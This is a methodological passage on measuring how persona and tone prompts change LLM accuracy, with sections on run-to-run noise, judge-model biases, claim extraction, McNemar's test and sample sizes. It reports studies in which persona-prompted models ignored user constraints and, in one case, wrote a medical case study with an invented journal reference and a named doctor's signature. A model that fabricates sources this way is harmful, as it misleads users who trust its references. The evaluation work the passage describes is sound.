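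In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested whether GPT-4o answers more accurately when people are rude to it. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT's help and phrased each in five tones. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one "Hey gofer, figure this out." They ran every version ten times. Average accuracy was 80.8 per cent for very polite prompts and 84.8 per cent for very rude ones, and a significance test on the ten run scores suggested that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

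But four per cent of 50 questions is two questions. There is a further weakness in the answer key, which also came from ChatGPT.

Ten runs of 50 questions produce 500 answers, but the published scores show that the runs were nearly identical. The very polite runs all scored 80 or 82 per cent and averaged 80.8, so six runs had 40 correct answers and four had 41. If the 500 answers had been independent, the number correct would typically have varied by nearly three questions from run to run. The model was almost certainly getting the same 40 or so questions right every time.

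Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. With N questions and R runs of each:

variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N

B is how much the model's chance of answering correctly varies between questions, and W is how much the result for one question varies between runs, on average. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the W term.

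For the very polite prompts, the run scores imply that W is about 0.005 and B about 0.150. The standard error, roughly how far the score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on all questions of this kind, is therefore 5.6 points after one run and 5.5 after ten. With 500 different questions, it would be 1.8 points after a single run.

Other researchers have measured the same problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, used 225 short scenarios with 30 runs each, giving 6,750 results. Treating these as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of one item by the same model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

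Repeating runs can help more when comparing two conditions than when scoring one model. Zhou and colleagues found that on 99 programming problems, repetition could narrow the margin of error on a model's score by at most 23 per cent, because models got the same result on all five runs for most problems. But when two conditions share the same questions, a hard question tends to be hard in both, so much of the B term cancels. Wang found that most of what remains is usually noise between runs, which averaging reduces. In one example with 164 programming problems, pairing the results by question lowered the smallest difference a researcher could reliably detect between two models from 11 points to 8, and adding averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. One model's answers with and without a persona may be even more alike than the answers of two different models, so repeats could help there too.

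Averaging over repeated runs still can't show whether an effect would appear on other questions. Suppose rudeness reliably corrects the answer to one question in 25 and changes nothing else. A set of 50 would contain two such questions on average, but about one set in eight would contain none. Running one of those sets a thousand times would never reveal the effect.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions on GPT-4o in February 2026, and the gap almost disappeared. *Mind Your Tone*, their second paper, reports 82.2 per cent for very polite prompts and 82.6 for very rude ones, a difference of a fifth of a question. Neutral prompts, which had been in the middle, now came last at 80.4. Dobariya and Kumar attribute most of the variation to noise. The provider may have changed the model, or the two questions behind the original gap may have been close calls that went the other way this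 time. Ten runs from a single session can't show which explanation is right.

The February tests also included Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which gave the same results on all ten runs, so the nine repeats added no information. It scored 84 per cent with neutral prompts and 92 per cent with very rude ones, a difference of four questions.

### Varying the wording

An evaluator who tests only one wording of a persona may be measuring the effect of that wording rather than the effect of the role. "You are a cardiologist" and "Answer as a heart specialist would" assign nearly the same role, so if only one of them improves accuracy, the role is probably not the reason.

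Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured how the wording of a neutral role affects results. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 162 personas that ranged from professions to religions and political ideologies. They compared these with "helpful assistant", 29 paraphrases of it, and a prompt with no role. The tests covered exam questions, popular misconceptions and questions on which social stereotypes can mislead.

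For every model and test, accuracy varied more across the 162 personas than across the 30 neutral roles, which mostly scored close to the prompt with no role. The largest gap between the best and worst personas was 38.56 points, for GPT-3.5 on popular misconceptions, where "asexual person" scored highest and "person with fascism ideology" lowest. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points. Some extra spread is expected, because 162 scores will usually cover a wider range than 30. If both groups came from the same bell curve, the range for the personas would be nearly a third wider than the range for the neutral roles. That is far too little to explain a 38-point gap, so the content of a persona clearly affected accuracy in some of these models.

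More variation does not mean better answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 prompts by their average accuracy across models, and the prompt with no role came first on the exam questions as a whole. Expert personas did better the more closely the questions matched their field. The psychologist ranked 56th overall, 20th on social science and 1st on psychology, where the prompt with no role was 3rd. But the 11 healthcare personas had an average rank of about 59 on health questions, and none of them beat the prompt with no role. The differences in accuracy may also be small, which ranks don't show. And because each persona had only one wording, the study measured the effect of paraphrasing for an assistant but not for a psychologist.

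The newer tone studies show how much a model's score can depend on the exact wording of a prompt. In the second *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar tested four models on 570 exam questions in seven tones. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4 per cent with neutral prompts and 71.2 per cent with threatening ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 60.5 per cent with flattery to 73.0 per cent with polite prompts, while the other two models varied by about two points or less. They also describe *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), in which three other models generally did better with neutral or very friendly prompts than with very rude ones, the reverse of the original finding.

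Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, again tested the same four models on 570 questions. This time they wrote new opening lines of similar length for each tone and told the models to reason step by step. The 11-point effect on GPT-5-nano disappeared. Its scores ranged from 86.2 to 87.0 per cent, and threatening prompts now scored slightly higher than neutral ones. Because the opening lines and the instructions both changed, the two studies can't show which change removed the effect. Either way, the earlier result didn't support a conclusion as broad as "threats make GPT-5-nano less accurate".

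Tone had a larger effect on answer length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers averaged 1,222 tokens after a neutral opening and 2,195 after a polite one, which made the neutral answers 44.3 per cent shorter. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, Kumar said that rude and urgent language produces shorter responses, and polite or flattering language longer ones.

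Differences in the requested answer length could also explain the results. The rude opening included the instruction "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for a single letter, but the polite one didn't ask for a short answer. To separate the effects of rudeness and brevity, an evaluator would need a rude opening that doesn't request a short answer and a polite one that does. Persona instructions need the same check, since either "busy" or "surgeon" in "You are a busy surgeon" may shorten the answer.

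## Scoring style, compliance and correctness separately

If an evaluator gives each answer a single mark out of ten, the mark stays the same when a persona prompt gains two points for presentation but loses two for a factual error. Separate scores for correctness, compliance and style show both changes. Some human examiners already work this way. In the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputed public tenders, the committee gives up to 90 points for substance and marks style and language separately, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025).

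### From answer to claims

Scoring correctness starts with listing the answer's checkable claims. The list would include "Mars has two moons" but not "What a splendid question". A language model can make the list. *TriQua* (2026) instructs a model to extract statements about the world that an outside fact-checker could in principle verify, without judging whether they are true. For a persona answer, the list should also leave out in-character remarks, such as "in my thirty years of practice", because they would reveal to the scorer that the answer came from a persona prompt.

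Models extract claims well from ordinary text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three others. Irony and anecdote may be harder to break into claims, so checking a sample from each condition by hand is worthwhile.

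Extra claims can raise an answer's factual score without correcting its errors. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting the same text into a different number of claims changes its score, and a talkative persona has a similar effect when it adds claims. An answer with one error in four claims is 75 per cent correct. If it adds six easy, true claims, it is 90 per cent correct but still contains the error. The main score should therefore cover only what the question asked for, with errors in the extra claims counted separately.

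### Scoring against the answer key

The scorer then sees the question, the answer key and the claims, but not the condition, and records the answer as right, wrong, refused or unreadable. Refusals need their own category because a persona can change how often a model answers, as the cautious instruction did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right by default and 30 wrong. With a persona it gets 64 right and 16 wrong, and refuses 20. It is right on 80 per cent of the questions it answers, but on only 64 per cent of all questions. Compared with the default of 70 per cent, the first figure alone would make the persona look like an improvement and the second would make it look like a failure.

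A response is unreadable if the scorer cannot tell what answer it gives, for example when a persona gives a speech about a multiple-choice question without picking an option. The judge model's output can also be unreadable. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, treats a judge's reply with no readable score as missing rather than guessing one. Missing scores can bias the comparison if one condition has more of them, so the evaluator should count them for each condition.

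Judge models often agree with people when given the correct answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answers matched a human scorer on 98 per cent or more of factual questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gave GPT-4o both the correct answer and a specific incorrect one. GPT-4o agreed with two human raters 90 and 86 per cent of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 96 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining errors come from strictness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model's grading differed from people's on about 12 per cent of legal answers, nearly always because the judge rejected answers that people accepted, such as true answers that lacked detail. A strict judge could therefore mark down a persona that speaks loosely.

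*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without an answer key tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and that judges with one will mark down correct answers that the key omits. Human examiners need clear criteria too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that got 1 mark from one examiner and 7 from another, because the first refused to overlook a missing section of the law.

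### Compliance and style

Scoring compliance requires a written list of what the prompt asked for. Software can check mechanical items, such as a word limit or a banned word, but "stay in character" is too vague to score until someone turns it into specific questions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a checklist to test for a nineteenth-century persona. To pass one item, a model asked about the current date must give a year in the 1800s as its own present, and dodging the question does not count.

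The test questions should not suggest the desired reply. Berczi and colleagues scored how often their Voldemort persona rationalised its claims in character. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when they replaced leading questions with open ones.

The best way to measure style is to count features where possible. Length can be measured in words, hedging by the number of expressions like "may" and "probably" per hundred words, and jargon by the number of terms from a list the evaluator draws up in advance. Clarity is harder to count, so it is better to ask people from the intended audience what the answer means and see how many get it right. Ratings of style are less dependable. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the judge and human reviewers agreed most on criteria with a clear structure and least on presentation and form.

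### One answer, three scores

In an invented example, a model is asked how many moons Mars has, who discovered them and when. It must answer in fewer than 40 words and end with a question for the reader. The correct answers are two, Asaph Hall and 1877. By default, the model writes: "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. Asaph Hall discovered both in 1877. Would you like to know more?"

Adding "You are a veteran astronomer" to the prompt produces this answer: "In my forty years at the telescope I have never tired of the two Martian satellites, Phobos and Deimos. Asaph Hall discovered both in 1878, at the Naval Observatory in Washington."

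| | Default answer | Persona answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness:** number of moons | Right | Right |
| Discoverer | Right | Right |
| Year | Right | Wrong |
| Extra claims | 1, right | 2, both right |
| **Compliance:** fewer than 40 words | Yes | Yes |
| Ends with a question | Yes | No |
| Speaks as an astronomer | Not asked | Yes |
| **Style:** length | 19 words | 31 words |
| Hedges | 0 | 0 |
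| Technical terms | 0 | 1 ("satellites") |

The persona answer stays in role, but it ignores one of the two instructions that both prompts shared and gets the year wrong. Four of its five claims are right, which would be a respectable 80%, but it fails on one of the three things the question asked. A reader who didn't know the date might well prefer this answer for its extra detail about the observatory.

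### What sways a judge model

Judge models used to favour whichever of two answers came first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that this bias has almost gone. The study gave judges pairs of answers, changed something that should not matter, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same prompt was repeated. Swapping the order changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two 2024 models, but at most 6 for five 2026 models. The newer judges also penalise padding, which the oldest one rewarded.

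They react to emotional tone and invented citations as strongly as before, though. In one set of tests, the judges had to choose the clearer of two correct answers. The 2026 models did so 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and 77 to 84 per cent of the time after the researchers added padding or emotion to one answer. (The rewriting may have made some of the clearer answers less clear.)

In those tests, an invented citation tended to count against an answer, but Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They took 500 questions about common misconceptions and added made-up references and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers, leaving the right ones plain. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8 per cent of the time. The smaller Gemma 4 26B did so 51.0 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. The two studies used different kinds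 of question, and some of the citations in the first were implausible. An evaluator therefore can't assume which way a persona's references will bias a judge.

Assertive wording had much less effect. Unlike the crowdworkers who missed most errors in assertive text, the three judges that Yin and colleagues tested chose correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was worded confidently and the right one hesitantly. But an expert persona is likely to add jargon and references as well as confidence.

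Formatting affects judges most when two answers are otherwise equal. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 pairs, four judges preferred the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human readers preferred it 57 per cent of the time. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, where the formatted answer was wrong and the plain one right, the judges were correct at least 91 per cent of the time.

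Several remedies help:

- Extracting the claims removes most of the formatting and the persona's voice, and a key gives the judge something to compare them with.
- Warning the judge about a specific bias can work surprisingly well. A warning about citations and jargon raised Claude's score from 78.8 to 90.6 per cent and Gemma's from 51.0 to 74.8. Asking the models to criticise their own first verdict helped less. They often recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, but let the verdict stand because the answer was still relevant.
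- The judge should come from a different model family than the answers, because judges favour their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different families can follow human ratings better than one large judge.

### When the judge's errors depend on the persona

A judge that makes the same errors in both conditions may still rank them correctly. The danger is a judge that is easier to fool in one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works through the arithmetic. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. The judge will then report an accuracy of

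p = θ × a + (1 − θ) × b

Suppose that accuracy is 70 per cent with and without a persona, and that the judge accepts 95 per cent of correct answers in both conditions. It also accepts 20 per cent of the wrong default answers and 40 per cent of the wrong persona answers, because the persona answers sound better. The reported accuracy is then 72.5 per cent by default and 78.5 per cent with the persona, a 6-point gain even though true accuracy is the same.

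If people score some of the answers as well, the evaluator can estimate a and b and solve for the true accuracy:

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

With each condition's own error rates, this correction gives an accuracy of 70 per cent for both. Measuring the judge's errors only on default answers would save work, but using the resulting b = 0.20 for the persona answers gives (0.785 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 78 per cent, which increases the false gain from 6 points to 8.

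Fiedler found errors of this kind when comparing two models on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the difference between a and b was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. People therefore need to score a sample of answers from each condition. Even then, a weak judge may be of little use, because dividing by a small a − b magnifies sampling error. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), this correction gave margins of error so wide that the results were largely uninformative, and other methods of combining human and judge scores did better.

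### Roles that call for a false or limited answer

For a cardiologist persona, the best answer is both in character and true. Some roles make that impossible.

| Role and question | Answer in character | True answer that breaks character |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-earther: "What shape is the Earth?" | "Flat, as anyone can see" | "Very nearly a sphere" |
| Six-year-old: "What is 17 × 6?" | "That's too hard" | "102" |
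| Darwin in 1882: "What carries inherited traits?" | "Tiny particles, which I call gemmules" | "DNA" |

Before scoring, the evaluator has to decide which answer the user wants. A novelist wants the answer about gemmules, while a pupil revising for a biology exam needs the one about DNA. The simplest solution is to use two answer keys, one for what is true and one for what the character would say, and to report both scores. Refusals need care because the child's reply, "That's too hard", doesn't answer the sum but is what the role requires.

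A wrong answer in character can also be an accident. If the six-year-old says 112, the model may be acting or it may have miscalculated. Asking the same question without the role helps to tell which. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) does this with 100 historical figures, asking about events after their deaths. *CHARM* (2026) also tests separately whether a model recognises that a character could not know about something and whether it respects that limit when it answers. For example, a model might correctly say that Darwin never heard of television, but still describe a favourite programme when answering as Darwin.

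Models have trouble simulating people less able than themselves. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, told seven models to answer school mathematics problems as a pupil who is bad at the subject. One-sentence descriptions of weak and strong pupils led to identical outputs, so the researchers wrote a detailed description that listed the weak pupil's difficulties and asked for realistic mistakes. Each model then answered 100 problems three times.

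OpenAI's o1 was 99.0 per cent accurate both with no persona and as the weak pupil, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 96.6 to 92.0 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 99.0 to 74.0. A judge model compared o1's reasoning as the weak and strong pupils and rated the contrast at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. As the weak pupil, o1 changed its style of reasoning but still answered just as accurately, so it complied only in part with an instruction that asked for mistakes.

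When the models could review and revise their answers to fit the role, Claude's score fell to 27.0 per cent and o1's stayed at 99.0. In this experiment a lower score means better compliance, up to a point. The researchers did not compare the results with real pupils, so 27 per cent may be no more realistic than 74. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may play roles better.

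Training is a likely cause, since developers reward correct and agreeable replies. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, similarly found that five open models expressed undesirable personality traits, such as carelessness and antagonism, less consistently than their more desirable opposites. Historical roles pose a further difficulty because the model has been trained on text written after the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting alone makes a model write convincingly as someone from an earlier period.

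### Deeper answers, less clear ones

Two studies from 2026 scored several qualities of persona answers separately. For the first, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,140 open questions across medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a generic expert role such as "You are an expert economist", and with a role chosen from 38 detailed descriptions. One method chose the detailed role by text similarity alone, and in another a second model picked the best match from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on each of six qualities.

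| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Best-matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Expert depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Up-to-date correctness | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 |
| Reported average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The average barely moved because the changes cancelled out. With the best-matched role instead of no role, scores for depth, safety and relevance rose by a total of 0.43 points, while scores for clarity and the two kinds of correctness fell by a total of 0.44. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the persona had almost no effect.

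Whether a role raised the average score depended on the type of question. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers with the best-matched role averaged 4.403 and answers without a role averaged 4.376. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers with the role averaged 4.319 and answers without one averaged 4.435. The role answers were longer and had more caveats and specialist terms, which may suit a worried patient better than someone trying to understand inflation.

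The accuracy scores come from a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and not from an answer key. It rated the role answers 0.049 points less accurate on a five-point scale. The real loss would be larger if the judge favoured professional language, and there may be no loss if it penalised that language. Anonymising the answers doesn't rule out either bias, because it removes the label but leaves the expert style. Xiao and colleagues warn that the judge may have such preferences.

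### Personas in real requests

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, started from real conversations in which users had given a model a role and a task. They removed the role to create a default version, and discarded tasks that depended on the role. They gave both versions the same one to three checkable constraints, such as a word count or a ban on commas. Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs, and another model played the user for several more turns.

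Software checked the constraints. For the other qualities, a judge model answered yes-or-no checklists, and the share of passes became a score from 1 to 5. A model had written the checklists from the version without the role, so both answers were judged on the same questions. Expert depth covers priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. Procedural completion measures whether a plan, table or program has all its parts and is ready to use. The score for avoiding unsupported specifics falls when an answer includes statistics, names or references with no basis in the conversation. Nobody looked these up, so some may be true.

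The table gives the change when the persona was added.

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural completion | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Domain correctness | Following all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 | +0.31 | −24.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 | +0.33 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 | +0.40 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 | +0.45 | −28.9 |
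| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 | +0.23 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.23 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −30.1 |

The clearest result is the drop in the last column, which does not depend on a judge. Every model broke the constraints more often with a persona. GPT-5.4 satisfied them 78 per cent of the time without a persona and 58 per cent with one. One user wanted a search pattern for finding mentions of a "13th-month salary" in German text, with no commas in the response. The default answer was just the pattern. With the analyst persona, the model added an introduction and notes containing four commas, including a note that the pattern had no commas, as requested. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as banned words and length, and less for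 those on titles and section labels. Longer answers explain little of this, since the odds of meeting a constraint with a persona were about an eighth of the default odds whether or not the researchers adjusted for length. A model can therefore follow the persona instruction but neglect the rest of the prompt.

Length explains part of the gain in depth. Among the Qwen models, whose answers grew most, the average gain was 0.97 points over all pairs and 0.46 when Ji and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length. The gain in procedural completion fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The small loss on unsupported specifics disappeared after they adjusted for length, which suggests that personas lead to more invented detail mainly by making answers longer. Of the 321 unsupported specifics they classified by hand, a third were statistics and a quarter were named people, places or institutions.

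Refusals complicate the depth scores. One user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. By default the model refused because the images did not exist, and it scored 1.0 for depth. As a "medical researcher" it wrote the study, including an unsupported journal article and a signature from a named doctor, and scored 5.0. The persona turned a refusal into an answer, which is different from making an answer deeper. An average that counts refusals as shallow answers mixes these two effects.

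Other gains look more substantial. Adding "as a data scientist" to a request for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries raised the depth score from 1.0 to 4.2. The new answer dealt with the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score does not measure whether this medical advice was sound.

The domain correctness column appears to show that personas make answers more correct, with gains for seven of the eight models. To test this, Ji and colleagues had four judges use the same checklists to score 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. All four scored the persona answers higher on depth and procedural completion, but they disagreed on domain correctness. Qwen3.5-397B scored the persona answers 0.08 points higher and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.02 higher, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.07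 lower and Claude Opus 4.8 0.15 lower. The original judge's domain correctness scores had also been checked against those of three people, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84. That agreement is close enough to tell a strong answer from a poor one, but not to show whether a persona made answers slightly more or less correct.

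## Working out whether changed answers are better answers

An answer key shows which answers are right, but the evaluator still has to compare the marks with and without the persona. The number of answers that a persona changed is a poor measure of accuracy, because a change can correct an error, introduce one or replace one wrong answer with another.

### The table of right and wrong

Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, once by default and once with an expert persona. (The figures are invented.)

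| | Right with the persona | Wrong with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| **Right by default** | 636 | 64 |
| **Wrong by default** | 70 | 230 |

Of the 230 questions the model got wrong both times, it gave the same wrong answer to 140 and two different wrong answers to 90.

The default score is 636 + 64 = 700, or 70.0 per cent, and the persona's score is 636 + 70 = 706, or 70.6 per cent. The 636 questions that were right both times cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

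accuracy difference = (70 − 64) / 1,000 = 0.6 points

The difference depends only on the 134 discordant pairs, the questions that the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. The 230 questions that were wrong both times don't affect it.

The persona also replaced 90 wrong answers with different wrong answers. In total it changed 64 + 70 + 90 = 224 answers, more than one in five, for a net gain of six correct answers. Someone who saw only the two scores would think that almost nothing had changed.

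Researchers have measured the same cancellation in compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, so accuracy barely changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons of this kind. The typical share of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

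The table also depends on reliable marking. In a small test on school mathematics problems, Singh changed only the rule that software used to find the final answer in a model's output, and measured accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. A persona that surrounds its answer with conversation could easily cause such a rule to fail, so it is worth reading a sample of the discordant pairs before trusting the totals.

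### McNemar's test

If a persona makes no difference to accuracy, each discordant pair is as likely to favour the default as the persona. The 134 pairs then behave like 134 tosses of a fair coin, and we would expect about 67 on each side. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

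χ² = (c − b)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions answered correctly only without the persona, and c is the number answered correctly only with it. The invented case gives (70 − 64)² / 134, or 0.27. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 60 per cent of the time, so the p-value is about 0.6. The six extra correct answers are no evidence that the persona helps.

A confidence interval is more informative. The standard error of the difference is

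√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

where n is the number of questions. That comes to 1.16 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.7 to +2.9 points. The persona could be costing nearly two points or adding nearly three.

A high p-value therefore doesn't show that the persona and the default are equally accurate. Singh recommends declaring a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and claiming equivalence only if the 90 per cent interval lies entirely within it. In the invented case that interval runs from −1.3 to +2.5, so the claim fails. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had a numerical margin declared beforehand.

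Kim, Yang and Jung published tables of this kind in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (2024). They had a language model suggest a suitable job for each question, then put "You are a" and the job title in the prompt. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the p-values come from McNemar's test on those counts.

| Test | Questions | Right only by default | Right only with the persona | Change in accuracy | p |
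|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 254 | 35 | 40 | +2.0 points | 0.56 |
| General-knowledge reasoning, yes or no (StrategyQA) | 2,290 | 236 | 282 | +2.0 | 0.04 |
| Following objects as people swap them | 750 | 97 | 136 | +5.2 | 0.01 |
| Following a coin as people flip it | 500 | 90 | 20 | −14.0 | below 0.001 |

The gains on AQuA and StrategyQA are the same size, but the StrategyQA gain is better evidence because it comes from nine times as many questions. It still isn't strong evidence, because running several tests gives several chances of a p-value below 0.05.

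The loss on coin flips is far too large to be luck in this one comparison. But Kim and colleagues also report averages over three runs for three models, in which the persona raised coin-flip accuracy by 9 points for GPT-4 and 12 for GPT-3.5, and lowered it by half a point for Llama 3. Ruling out chance for one table with McNemar's test doesn't show that a different model or prompt would produce a similar table.

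### Changed answers are doubtful answers

The invented table also shows that an answer is less likely to be right when the persona and the default disagree. The two gave the same answer to 776 questions, and 636 of those answers (82 per cent) were right. On the 224 questions where they differed, the default was right 29 per cent of the time and the persona 31 per cent. Neither was right on 90 of them.

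The persona's answer is therefore slightly more likely to be right than the default answer it replaced, but either is much less reliable than an answer that stayed the same. The likely reason is that a model gives the same answer to a question it knows well, whatever the prompt, while an added line can easily tip an uncertain answer one way or the other. In this case the persona changed 53 per cent of the wrong default answers and only 9 per cent of the right ones. (Some of the 224 would also have changed if the evaluator had simply run the default prompt again, which is why a test needs a noise floor.)

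StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so any change between readable answers must turn a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The 1,772 answers that stayed the same were right 75 per cent of the time. Among the 518 that changed, the default answer was right 46 per cent of the time and the persona answer 54 per cent, so someone without the answer key would have had little basis for choosing between them.

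When a persona clearly lowers accuracy, the default answer can be more likely to be right where the two disagree. On the coin-flip problems, 94 per cent of the answers the persona left unchanged were right, and where it changed the answer, the default was right 82 per cent of the time. But a user can apply this only if they already know that the persona lowers accuracy. Otherwise, a disagreement is a reason to doubt both answers and check the question some other way.

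### How many questions a test needs

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can work out how small a difference it could reliably detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about videos, uses a standard approximation. If d is the share of discordant pairs, the smallest reliably detectable difference is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / n)

The 1.96 comes from requiring a p-value below 0.05. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80 per cent power, which means that four out of five such tests will detect a true difference this large. Tests of this size are less likely to detect smaller differences.

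With 1,000 questions and 13.4 per cent discordant pairs, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 3.2 points. Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ:

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

To confirm a 2-point gain, an evaluator would need 7.85 × 0.134 / 0.02², or about 2,600 questions. Confirming a true gain of 0.6 points, the difference in the invented case, would take about 29,000.

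| True gain | 5% discordant | 13.4% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 questions | 10,500 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,600 | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 440 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions. By this formula, a test on the 254 algebra problems could reliably detect only differences of about 9.5 points or more, so it would usually have missed a persona that added 5 points.

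The share of discordant pairs matters as much as the number of questions. According to the video audit, a 3.0-point gain from one technique is more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another, because the first produced far fewer discordant pairs on the same number of questions. Difficulty matters less than one might expect. Singh found that an evaluator needs only about a third as many exam questions from GPQA as from MMLU, an easier set, to show that a compressed model matches the original. Compression typically produced discordant pairs on 4.8 per cent of GPQA questions and 14.0 per cent of MMLU questions.

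Testing the persona and the default on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. With separate sets and 70 per cent accuracy, each set would need about 8,200 questions to detect a 2-point gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons that also accounts for repeated runs.

### Steady scores, unsteady answers

A persona's score may be almost constant across different prompts while the questions it gets right keep changing. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested this on five open models with about 5,000 multiple-choice questions and 41 personas, including "a human" and no persona at all. They tried every persona in 48 settings, which combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. They then calculated three measures of instability:

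- **Accuracy instability** is the average gap in a persona's accuracy between two settings.
- **Outcome instability** is how much a persona's rank among the 41 moves from setting to setting. Changes of rank count for more when the personas' scores are far apart, because a trivial difference can reorder personas that are almost tied.
- **Question instability** starts with the questions that a persona got right in at least one setting, and gives the percentage that it did not get right in all of them.

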